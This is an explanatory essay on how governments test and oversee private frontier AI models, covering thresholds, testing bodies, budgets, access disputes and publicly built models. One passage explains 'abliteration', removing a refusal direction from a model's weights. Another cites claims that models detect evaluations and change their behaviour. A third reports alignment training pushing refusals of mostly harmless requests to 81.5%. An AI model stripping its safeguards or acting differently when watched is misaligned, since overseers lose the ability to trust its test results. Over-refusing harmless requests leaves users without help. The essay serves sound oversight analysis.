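# Government oversight of private prediction models: the expertise it takes, and who oversees the overseers

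## Prediction models, dangerous thresholds and the bodies that watch them

A prediction model is a program, fitted to data, that estimates something its user has not yet observed. Banks use models to estimate which borrowers will fail to repay, and insurers use them to estimate what a hurricane will cost. A chatbot uses a model that estimates the next word of a text. Private companies build many of these models, and some can do harm well beyond the company's own customers, so governments try to oversee them. This is difficult because the builders usually understand a model better than the officials who have to judge it.

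*Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues, 2019) defines a predictive model broadly enough to cover all of these cases. Such a model estimates an outcome from a set of inputs, and its makers derive it from known cases, called the training set. In the report's example, they measure the height and weight of a sample of people and find the line that fits the points most closely. The line then gives an estimated weight for anyone whose height is known. The outcome need not lie in the future, as long as nobody can measure it directly.

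A bank's model takes inputs such as income and past arrears and estimates the chance that a borrower will default, or fail to repay. The bank multiplies that chance by the sum it has lent and by the share of that sum it would lose in a default. A 2% chance of default on a £200,000 mortgage, with 30% of the money lost, gives an expected loss of £1,200. A hurricane model simulates thousands of possible storm seasons, estimates the wind at each insured building, converts wind into damage and adds up the cost. The insurer uses these totals to estimate the chance that a year's claims will exceed a given sum. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given the words so far.

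For a long time, governments kept up with private companies in prediction modelling. The British government hired its first official actuary in the 1830s, and Gavaghan and colleagues argue that public and commercial models have resembled each other ever since. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, break this pattern. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven of them in May 2026, each built by a private company.

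### How training on prediction yields abilities nobody specified

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with random weights, so the first predictions are useless. A computer feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction with the word that came next, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody has to mark the predictions, because the text already contains the answers.

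The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct word. The error is about 4.6 if that probability was 1%, about 0.7 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%. Training at this stage consists only of lowering the average error.

Much of the text is computer code and discussion of what is wrong with it. Suppose a passage contains a program that copies a user's input into a space for 64 characters without checking the input's length. An attacker can exploit that mistake by sending more than 64 characters. Further down, a programmer has posted the fix, a line that checks the length. To give that line a high probability, the network needs to represent in some form how big the space is and what the program does with it. Over millions of such passages, the small changes that reduce the network's error produce calculations that track how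 code behaves, even though no engineer wrote a rule for spotting the flaw.

Companies then train the network further on tasks such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, and adjust the weights to favour the attempts that worked. The skill is therefore partly intended, since the companies want the network to program well. But a network that can repair flaws can generally find them too, including in other people's software.

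Sexton reports that by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted their latest models to selected companies and organisations, because the models were so effective at attacking and defending computer systems. The aim, according to Sexton, was to let those users patch their software quickly. The British government has used the same ability in two pilots, where frontier models helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of these were serious, but the pilots do show that the ability is useful outside a laboratory.

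Sexton calls such abilities emergent and describes them as unpredictable. The average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as companies train larger models on more text, but it gives little indication of which tasks a new model can do, so somebody has to test the model to find out.

### Danger from error and danger from capability

Suppose the bank's 2% is wrong and the true chance of default is 6%. The expected loss on the mortgage is then £3,600, and a bank that allowed for £1,200 has set aside too little. If it has made the same mistake on a few hundred thousand mortgages, it may fail and cause other banks to fail too. Similarly, a hurricane model that underestimates damage can leave an insurer unable to pay claims after a storm. Both kinds of model are dangerous when they are wrong, so making them more accurate makes them safer.

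A frontier model becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. A model that can break into a hospital's computers in one attempt out of a thousand is a poor tool and not much of a threat. If the next version succeeds in one attempt out of two, it is a far better tool and, in the wrong hands, a far greater threat, even though nothing in it has malfunctioned.

A bank regulator can use outcomes as evidence by waiting a few years and comparing predicted defaults with real ones. For hurricane models the wait is much longer, since a loss with a 1% chance of occurring in any year may not occur for a century. The overseer of a frontier model has to test it beforehand, because the outcome it would otherwise wait for is the harm itself.

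It also changes the company's incentives, though not in a simple way. A bank's owners lose money when its model is badly wrong, which gives them a reason to get it right, but they gain when the model slightly underestimates risk, because the bank can then set less money aside. An AI company has an interest in capability itself, because that is what it sells.

The two dangers partly overlap. Frontier models also do harm by being wrong, for instance when one gives bad medical advice. The Cabinet Office worries about loss of control as well, meaning autonomous systems that evade human oversight, and that risk depends as much on what a model tends to do as on what it can do. A capability test is itself an estimate, so the overseer can make a dangerous error by missing something the model can do.

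### Thresholds and evaluations

A dangerous threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a law or a company's own rules require extra safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's rules in 2025 required it to protect a model more tightly against theft and misuse if the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied those safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it had not established this.

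Lawmakers have often preferred to regulate by something that a company can simply count. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for its capability. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the number of weights by the number of words (strictly, words and pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. By this rule, a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion words of training text would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold.

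A compute threshold is useful because a company can work out, before training starts, whether the law will apply. Its weakness is that it measures the operations used in training rather than the model's abilities. Sexton, drawing on counts by the research group Epoch AI, writes that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by June 2025, and that 239 are projected to be above 10^26 by 2030. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are far from the frontier. It can also miss a model whose developers got more ability out of less computing. European officials can designate such a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if it falls below the threshold. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26, and Sexton notes that neither state's law explicitly provides for designating models below the threshold.

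The alternative to counting operations is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In October 2026, for example, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test tasks in chemistry, through a partnership with a US government body. Its purpose is to help government agencies determine the risk that AI models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An evaluation is a more direct measure of the danger than a count of operations, but it is harder to carry out well, and people can disagree about how close a given score is to a dangerous threshold.

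### Who does what

The company trains the model, holds its weights and records, runs the earliest tests and, unless a law prevents it, decides when to release the model. A testing body is a government organisation that evaluates models but may have no power to make or enforce rules. A regulator is a public authority that can make or enforce rules. A licensed private checker is a private organisation that a government authorises to audit or supervise AI companies. Legislative bills call it an independent verification organisation. "Overseer" means any of these three bodies.

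In other industries, the same agency often tests products and sets the rules for them. The Associated Press gave the example of cars in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The US road-safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets the national safety standards. For AI, governments have mostly kept the two jobs separate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and now part of the Cabinet Office, tests advanced models and researches ways to make them safer. It can warn a company but cannot stop a release. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, made a non-binding appeal to AI companies: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

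The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also helps industry write voluntary standards. In late 2026 NIST was inviting comments on CAISSI's draft voluntary guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from AI in carrying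 out a task.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its powers include evaluating models, requesting information and measures from companies, and applying sanctions (European Commission, *European AI Office*). The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

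### The information gap and accountability

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

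Those requests are meant to narrow the information gap, the difference between what a company knows about its model and what its overseer knows. Part of the gap is a lack of facts, such as how much computing went into training or what happened in an incident, and a regulator with legal powers can demand those. Another part is a lack of the skill to interpret them, which legal powers can't supply. An official may receive a thousand pages of test records and be unable to tell whether the tests were any good.

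Even a testing body that knew everything the company knows would not fully know what the model can do, because the company doesn't either. The British government seems to have had this in mind when it set up its institute. The founding mission, set out in the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise" from sudden advances in AI that few people had foreseen. On that view, a testing body should discover things nobody yet knows, as well as catch up with the company.

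Accountability is the duty to explain one's decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. An AI company in Europe now owes that duty to the AI Office, which can question and fine it. But an overseer can also make bad decisions, such as passing a dangerous model or holding back a harmless one, and outsiders may find its reasons as hard to assess as the company's. In the United States, Congress and the public have little to judge CAISSI's testing by without its reports on how safely AI systems performed. ABC News reports that members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISSI had stopped publishing them.

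This leaves three questions. What must an overseer know and be able to do to recognize when a private model is nearing a dangerous threshold? Should governments build their own prediction models? And who oversees the overseer once it has the expertise and the power?

Opinions on these questions fall roughly into four camps. The first wants expert testers inside government who have the skill and early access to examine models before release. The second wants governments to build models themselves, partly to learn by doing and partly to have a challenger model, which a regulator builds or commissions to check the results of private models. The third wants governments to license and supervise private checkers, believing that private organisations can hire experts and update their methods faster than a ministry can. The fourth wants a limited government role and would rely mainly on existing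 law, the courts and companies' own interest in safety, because it sees a powerful regulator as itself a danger.

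## The case for expert testers inside government

Supporters of expert testers inside government argue that an official who receives a thousand pages of a company's test records can't check the company's conclusion if nobody in the government could have run the tests. The official can only repeat the conclusion or distrust it on instinct. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, makes this case for the United States. Companies keep much of what they know about frontier models secret because they compete, and what does become public tends to circulate among specialists. Officials get occasional briefings, which IFP calls "high-level and sanitized". Nobody has the staff to find out, for example, whether AI systems already on the government's secure networks contain flaws that an attacker could use. IFP therefore wants a team with "the mandate, access, and technical skill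 to produce answers the market won't".

Some people who want less regulation also want expert testers inside government. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* praises President Trump for repealing AI rules, but also asks Congress to give CAISSI $50 million to $100 million a year. One of its arguments is that a small office tracking the growth of AI computing could have forecast today's electricity shortage years ahead, so the government could have started removing obstacles to new power supply sooner. It also argues that only the federal government can test models thoroughly for abilities that matter to national security and coordinate classified threat assessments across agencies.

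Whether a regulator needs experts depends on the kind of rules it enforces. A specific rule might require a company to run a named test by a set procedure, and an inspector with a checklist can see whether it did. A principle might require frontier models to be "safe and secure", and an inspector can't enforce that without judging whether the company's precautions are good enough. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with principles, because the risks are poorly understood and specific rules would quickly go out of date. It also tells governments to "urgently build up regulatory capacity", since principles have little effect without someone able to apply them. This advice assumes that companies are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging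 a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The paper says that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to rely more on specific rules.

A government could pay an outside firm to do the testing instead of hiring civil servants for it, but it would still need at least a few experts of its own to tell a good firm from a bad one. How many more it needs depends on how much of the testing it wants to do itself.

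### What testers need to be able to do

**Designing tests.** A tester has to decide which harm a test represents, then break that harm into steps that a computer can set and score. To find out whether a model could take over a company's network, testers might build an imitation network, plant flaws in it and record how far the model gets. They need statistics as well as programming. A model with a true success rate of 14% would fail all 20 tasks in a test about one time in twenty, so failing them all doesn't prove that a model is harmless. IFP expects that a set of tests, once built, can run for many years without major changes, freeing the engineers who built it for other work. That looks optimistic, because many of the standard tests of 2025 are already too easy for the best models.

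**Elicitation** is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Testers give the model tools such as a code editor, reword its instructions, allow it more time or train it further on similar tasks. Suppose a model breaks into a test server in 2% of attempts, each independent of the others. A tester who tries five times will probably see no success, but an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of getting in at least once. Performance also depends heavily on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools, and testers can only find the best arrangement by experiment. The job suits a machine-learning engineer who has worked closely with many models, and most such people work for the companies.

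One long attempt at a test can produce a transcript with hundreds of pages of reasoning and commands, and the score may mislead. The model may have failed because the question was faulty, or passed by trying every possible answer until one worked. Someone who understands the task has to read the transcript to find out. Testers can use another model to sort the transcripts first, but then they have to check the sorting.

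**Knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.** A chemist who has never worked on weapons may not know which step in making a nerve agent defeats most amateurs, and a test that omits that step measures very little. Governments employ people who do know, and much of their knowledge is classified. A private company can't get that knowledge simply by hiring people, which seems to be the best argument for doing at least some testing inside government. IFP expects CAISSI to work with departments such as Energy and Homeland Security to build its tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

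**Secure computing.** Testers may hold an unreleased model and a written record of the most dangerous things it can do. Foreign spies would want both, so the testing body needs secure computers and security engineers to run them. The US government is short of such computers. The America First Policy Institute cites Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, which acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work in 2025. Central Command's chief data officer called this a "really huge, significant amount" of computing by the standards of the Defense Department's classified networks. Commercial data centres routinely held tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips that year.

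Before a release, a company may argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that safeguards will stop people from using that ability. A government examiner has to find any weak step in the argument. A company might report that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who rewords it 500 times should expect about five answers. Spotting this problem takes no special equipment, but the examiner has to think like an attacker and be confident enough to tell a large company that its argument fails.

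### Examining the company as well as the model

All of this work concerns a model, or a company's claims about one. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should focus on the large companies that build frontier models. They say a drug's maker can rarely make it more dangerous once it has left the factory, whereas a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight if its procedures fail. They think AI companies are more like banks, because the safety of a widely used AI system depends on continuous monitoring.

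Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign state steals it. An employee might sabotage the company's internal safety systems. A company might also own a very capable model that knows nothing secret about biological weapons, and a much weaker one that does. Each model could pass its own test, yet the two could be dangerous together. A testing body that receives one finished model at a time would probably miss all three problems.

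Bank examiners already inspect how a company operates. They read loan files, question staff and check whether the bank followed its own procedures, and at the largest American banks some of them work on the premises. An AI examiner could ask who can copy the model's weights, what the company uses a model for before release, and how often managers have overruled the safety team. This work is closer to auditing than to machine learning, so a body staffed only by machine-learning researchers would do it badly.

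Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that such a law could apply, for example, to any company spending more than $1 billion a year on general AI research and development. Officials can track spending more easily than abilities, and it changes more slowly. A law that applied only to models with known dangerous abilities would also give companies a reason not to look for those abilities. But a spending threshold would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan also don't expect examiners to replace the companies' own research. They think that even under strong regulation, the public will have to rely on large developers to investigate the risks for the foreseeable future.

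### What a US testing body would cost

IFP estimated the cost of the work by listing the tasks that the Trump administration had already given CAISI and grouping them into four workstreams. A limited version of the centre would cost $26 million a year. It would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but have little time to work with industry or foreign partners. A full version, able to do every task, would cost up to $84 million.

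IFP starts with a salary of $195,200 a year for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, a ratio taken from NIST's accounts, to cover the other costs of running the organisation, for a total of about $350,000 per employee. Dividing a workstream's cost by that figure shows roughly how many people it involves.

| Workstream in the full version | Cost per year | Approximate staff at $350,000 each |
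|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | about $32 million | not comparable |

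The four workstreams would cost $52 million and employ just under 150 people. America First Policy Institute puts CAISI's present staff at 20 to 30, so the full version would need at least five times as many. IFP sets computing at only 8% of staff and overhead costs, or somewhat under $6 million a year. That is plausible for testing other people's models but far too little to train frontier models.

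CAISI's funding is much lower, though published figures differ in what they count. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. IFP adds half of the loan to the appropriation and gets $15 million for the year. America First Policy Institute instead counts $30 million since 2024 and writes that the centre has no regular annual appropriation. That is hard to reconcile with the $10 million, unless "regular" means guaranteed from year to year. For 2027 the administration requested $27 million, close to IFP's limited version. It drew up that request before the models released in spring 2026 surprised much of the government with their hacking abilities.

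Britain spends far more relative to its size. In 2025, AISI reported funding of £66 million a year, somewhat under $90 million, and more than 100 technical staff. The full US centre would cost about as much as AISI already does. The America First Policy Institute puts AISI's funding at over $330 million, but that is the total committed, not an annual budget. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it devoted the same share of government spending to it as Britain does.

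The estimate is probably too low on salaries. IFP applies a single salary to everyone, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. The America First Policy Institute cites pay of over $500,000 for a median software engineer in the AI industry. If the centre paid everyone $500,000 and its other costs rose in proportion, the full version would cost about $215 million, roughly a quarter of the $850 million. This is a generous upper estimate, because overheads wouldn't rise that much in practice.

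### Whether governments can hire the people

The money is of little use if nobody qualified will take the job. The America First Policy Institute lists the obstacles in the United States. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at $195,200, and total pay including bonuses at $250,600. Hiring is slow. Experts from industry may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which would cost some more than the cut in salary.

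AISI's experience suggests that low pay is less of an obstacle than it looks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range was worth about as much as the American limit of $195,200, so Britain hired more than 100 technical people at salaries the US government could also have paid.

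This is encouraging but not conclusive. Salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco, so an engineer gives up less by joining AISI. The number of people hired also doesn't measure how many of the best candidates turned the institute down, or how long recruits will stay. Still, the America First Policy Institute itself observes that many leading AI researchers choose an employer for its mission and start-up atmosphere, and a government can offer both. When the US government announced its Tech Force, which would bring 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for one or two years, it received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month.

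Keeping people may be harder than attracting them. The US centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. That month, reporters learned that NIST was preparing to dismiss recently hired staff, a group that included almost everyone at the centre, which was barely a year old. Higher salaries would not have removed that uncertainty. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to write the centre and its mission into law, partly so that a later government can't easily redirect it.

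It also proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. This would avoid the salary problem and perhaps the loss of shares. However, an engineer who spends the rest of the year at an AI company would have a conflict of interest when testing its models or a competitor's.

### Whether companies will let them in

AISI has expert testers but no legal right to the models. It depends on companies to share them voluntarily, and that arrangement broke down in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, the stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.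 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI may therefore have begun losing access before the request became public.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Testing before release happens on a tight schedule, so a company that kept to its launch date during those 17 days could have left AISI with little or no time to test the model. AISI can test a model after release, like anyone else, but by then its warnings come too late to affect the launch.

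The episode is a serious problem for the first camp, because the institute's skill did not change what happened. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Parliament could close part of this gap by making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But the companies and most of their computers are in the United States, and Parliament could not easily stop the US government from telling an American company not to share its unreleased models abroad.

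Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on early access. They say it should help British testing firms grow and should do more research on subjects such as how to verify claims about AI systems. Many firms and institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Work of this kind would keep the institute useful if companies denied it access again, but the government would not learn from it what the next model can do.

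The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than AISI but is weaker in technical staff. The EU AI Act allows it to bring in independent experts when it evaluates a model, to access the model through a programming interface and to ask for the source code. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so the number who could run a difficult evaluation must have been much smaller. Companies can't lawfully ignore the office, as they can AISI, but it may still struggle to assess the answers they give.

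### American proposals for access

The United States has so far kept access voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order covers only one danger, advanced cyber capability. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are above the threshold after consulting other officials. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

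The order gives the NSA a much larger role than NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which is only consulted. This makes sense for cyberattacks, where the NSA has expertise that a standards agency lacks, but that expertise doesn't help with biology or chemistry. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps. A major developer may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. Once the government has collected sensitive details about many companies' models, its systems become a more attractive target for hackers.

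Companies may also be less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies that know this have a reason to cooperate whether or not the order requires it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The federation doesn't want the public to accept such judgments on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres are outside the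 agencies but work almost entirely for the government, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and using them would widen the pool of experts without the government having to employ them all directly. A second assessment would take time, which the federation considers manageable, but it would have to fit into a review of at most 30 days.

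Bills in Congress would replace the companies' consent with a legal duty. In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" and a law requiring every company to accept them. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared the main proposals in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Both proposals and the rival FRONTIER Act, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department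 with the power to block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to what the first camp wants. An evaluator inside the company can see a model during training and watch how staff use it before release. They can also examine the company in the way Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, and no foreign government can cut off their access with a phone call. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is several generations of models at the current pace. The measures would also need many more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten companies at the American frontier. If CAISSI divided its present staff among them, each would get two to six evaluators, and nobody would be left to design the tests.

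## The case for governments building their own models

An evaluator stationed inside an AI company still watches other people train models. The second camp thinks governments also need to train some themselves, partly to learn what they can't learn by watching and partly to have a model that no company controls. But "building a model" can mean an experiment that costs less than a laptop or a laboratory that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and an argument that justifies one may not justify the other.

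### What a government might build

The cheapest option is to train small research models to study a particular risk. A testing body could train two models that are identical except that one's training data excludes text about dangerous viruses, then compare what they can do. Nobody can run that experiment on a finished frontier model. In 2025, researchers from AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI did something similar with models of 6.9 billion weights. The models trained on filtered text had less knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers' attempts to train it back in largely failed.

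Training a model with 7 billion weights on 500 billion words of text takes about 2 × 10^22 operations. At the speed that engineers at Switzerland's national supercomputing centre have achieved, one advanced chip would take about 19,000 hours. At $2.50 an hour, a plausible price though rents vary a good deal, renting the chip would cost the government just under $50,000. A model with 1 billion weights, trained on 100 billion words, would cost under $1,500. But models this small may lack the dangerous ability the government wants to study.

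A government can also take an existing open model, one whose weights anyone can download, and alter it for testing. The Apertus team did this with its own language models, which two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the national supercomputing centre. According to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the team made versions of each release candidate with the refusals removed and gave outside evaluators access to them, so that refusals would not keep the evaluators from measuring what the models could do.

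The technique, called abliteration, works on the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes a request. Researchers average these lists over requests that the model refuses, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction r associated with refusing. They then edit the weights so that each list x becomes x − (x·r)r, which removes the part of x that lies along r. The edited model rarely refuses. This takes a few hours on a handful of chips, so nearly all of the effort goes into testing the result. An overseer learns how much of a model's apparent safety depends on refusals that an attacker could remove. But the method requires the weights, and most frontier companies don't release theirs.

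The third possibility is a challenger model, which a government builds to check a private one. Regulators have built them for banks, hurricanes and nuclear reactors, where both models estimate the same quantity and the regulator can compare the two numbers. A language model produces no single number to compare, so a challenger would have to work less directly. A government might train a series of models of increasing size, give each the same hacking test and extend the curve of their scores to the size of a company's new model. If the company reported a score far below the curve, the overseer would ask whether the company's testers had drawn out the model's best performance. Each of the larger models would cost millions of dollars. No government appears to have built a challenger to check a frontier company.

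The most ambitious proposal is a publicly owned frontier model. Its builders would discover new abilities at about the same time as the companies, perhaps earlier, and would know exactly how they had trained the model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies run such a project jointly with companies. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars soon and tens of billions later, and expected the data centre for the largest run possible by 2030 to require hundreds of billions in cumulative investment.

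### The argument that an overseer must build

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some knowledge about AI models comes only from building them.
2. An overseer needs that knowledge to judge how close a model is to a dangerous threshold.
3. The overseer can't get it by hiring or borrowing people who have it.
4. So the overseer must build models itself.

There is good evidence that building a model teaches things nobody expected to learn. In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe the engineering behind the first Apertus models and write that success was "far from guaranteed". When the team checked large numbers of websites for permission to use their text, outside internet providers raised the alarm because the traffic looked like an attack. The smaller of the two models strained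 the storage system more than the larger one because it processed text faster, and faults that the engineers thought they had fixed came back. Almost all of these lessons are about running a supercomputer, though, and have little bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

Building version 1.5 taught the team lessons closer to an overseer's job. The team extended the models' ability to find information in very long documents, then trained them on shorter examples, and the ability collapsed. Another round of training on long documents restored it. A tester who examined the model before that last round would have recorded a weakness that a little more training could remove. Someone who has watched this happen will be slower to accept a low score as proof that an ability is missing. The team also found that training the smaller model to follow its makers' principles and preferences raised its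 refusal rate on a set of mostly harmless requests from 3.6% to 81.5%. An overseer who looked only at refusals of harmful requests could mistake this change for a large gain in safety.

On the other hand, anyone can read about these episodes in the published report, so the word "only" in the first premise seems too strong. But reading may not instill the habit of suspecting the right thing at the right moment. Building a model also has limits as a way to learn. Xu and colleagues had all the weights, training texts and intermediate versions, but they "do not claim to understand the internal behavior" of their models. They learned from their tests how often a failure occurred but not why.

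The second premise is the argument's weakest. In *Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise that outsiders tend to confuse. People with contributory expertise can do a field's work and add to it, while people with interactional expertise can follow the field's arguments and talk with practitioners as near equals but can't do the work themselves. Collins is the standard example of interactional expertise. According to an *American Scientist* review of the pair's later book, Collins learned through long study of physicists who search for gravitational waves to discuss the subject in a way that passes for expertise, but cannot do the experiments or work through the mathematics. The reviewer credits the book with showing that interactional expertise is sometimes good enough for practical purposes.

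An official who examines a company's argument that its model is safe mainly needs interactional expertise, enough to recognize a weak test and ask the follow-up question that will expose it. But testers who retrain a model to elicit a hidden ability are doing the same work as the company's engineers, and if they do it badly, they will report that the model is safer than it is. So the second premise is true of some of the overseer's work. That work requires skill in adapting and testing finished models, which people can acquire by altering open models and training small ones, so the distinction doesn't imply that an overseer must have kept 4,000 chips running for three months.

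People who haven't built anything can also contribute. Collins and Evans count sheep farmers' expertise as continuous with that of scientists who study environmental radiation, although the farmers have no certificates in the subject. The government chemists who help design weapons tests are in a similar position.

The same paper contains a better argument for governments building models, or at least staying close to people who do. Collins and Evans observe that scientists at the centre of a dispute are slow to become certain because their rivals keep responding, while scientists one step outside become certain sooner because they rely on simplified accounts from journals and colleagues. Officials who know frontier models only through briefings are outsiders too, and they also have to make yes-or-no decisions, which tends to make them disregard small doubts. Their mistake may be overconfidence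 rather than ignorance. A few months of failed experiments on small models would correct it fairly cheaply.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, puts the requirement more broadly: oversight assumes that overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee. That seems right, and it partly supports the second camp. But Rost also argues that this assumption is failing for the most capable systems, because recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training records doesn't solve this. If so, a government that trained its own frontier model would have the same difficulty evaluating it as the companies have with theirs.

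The obvious reply to the third premise is that governments can hire former company employees. Several of AISI's early research leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the British government gained their contributory expertise without having to train a frontier model. Even the Swiss public builders relied a good deal on companies' expertise. Engineers from the chip maker Nvidia and the computer maker HPE co-wrote the account by Coles and colleagues, and HPE fixed a fault in its own network software that had slowed training at the largest scale.

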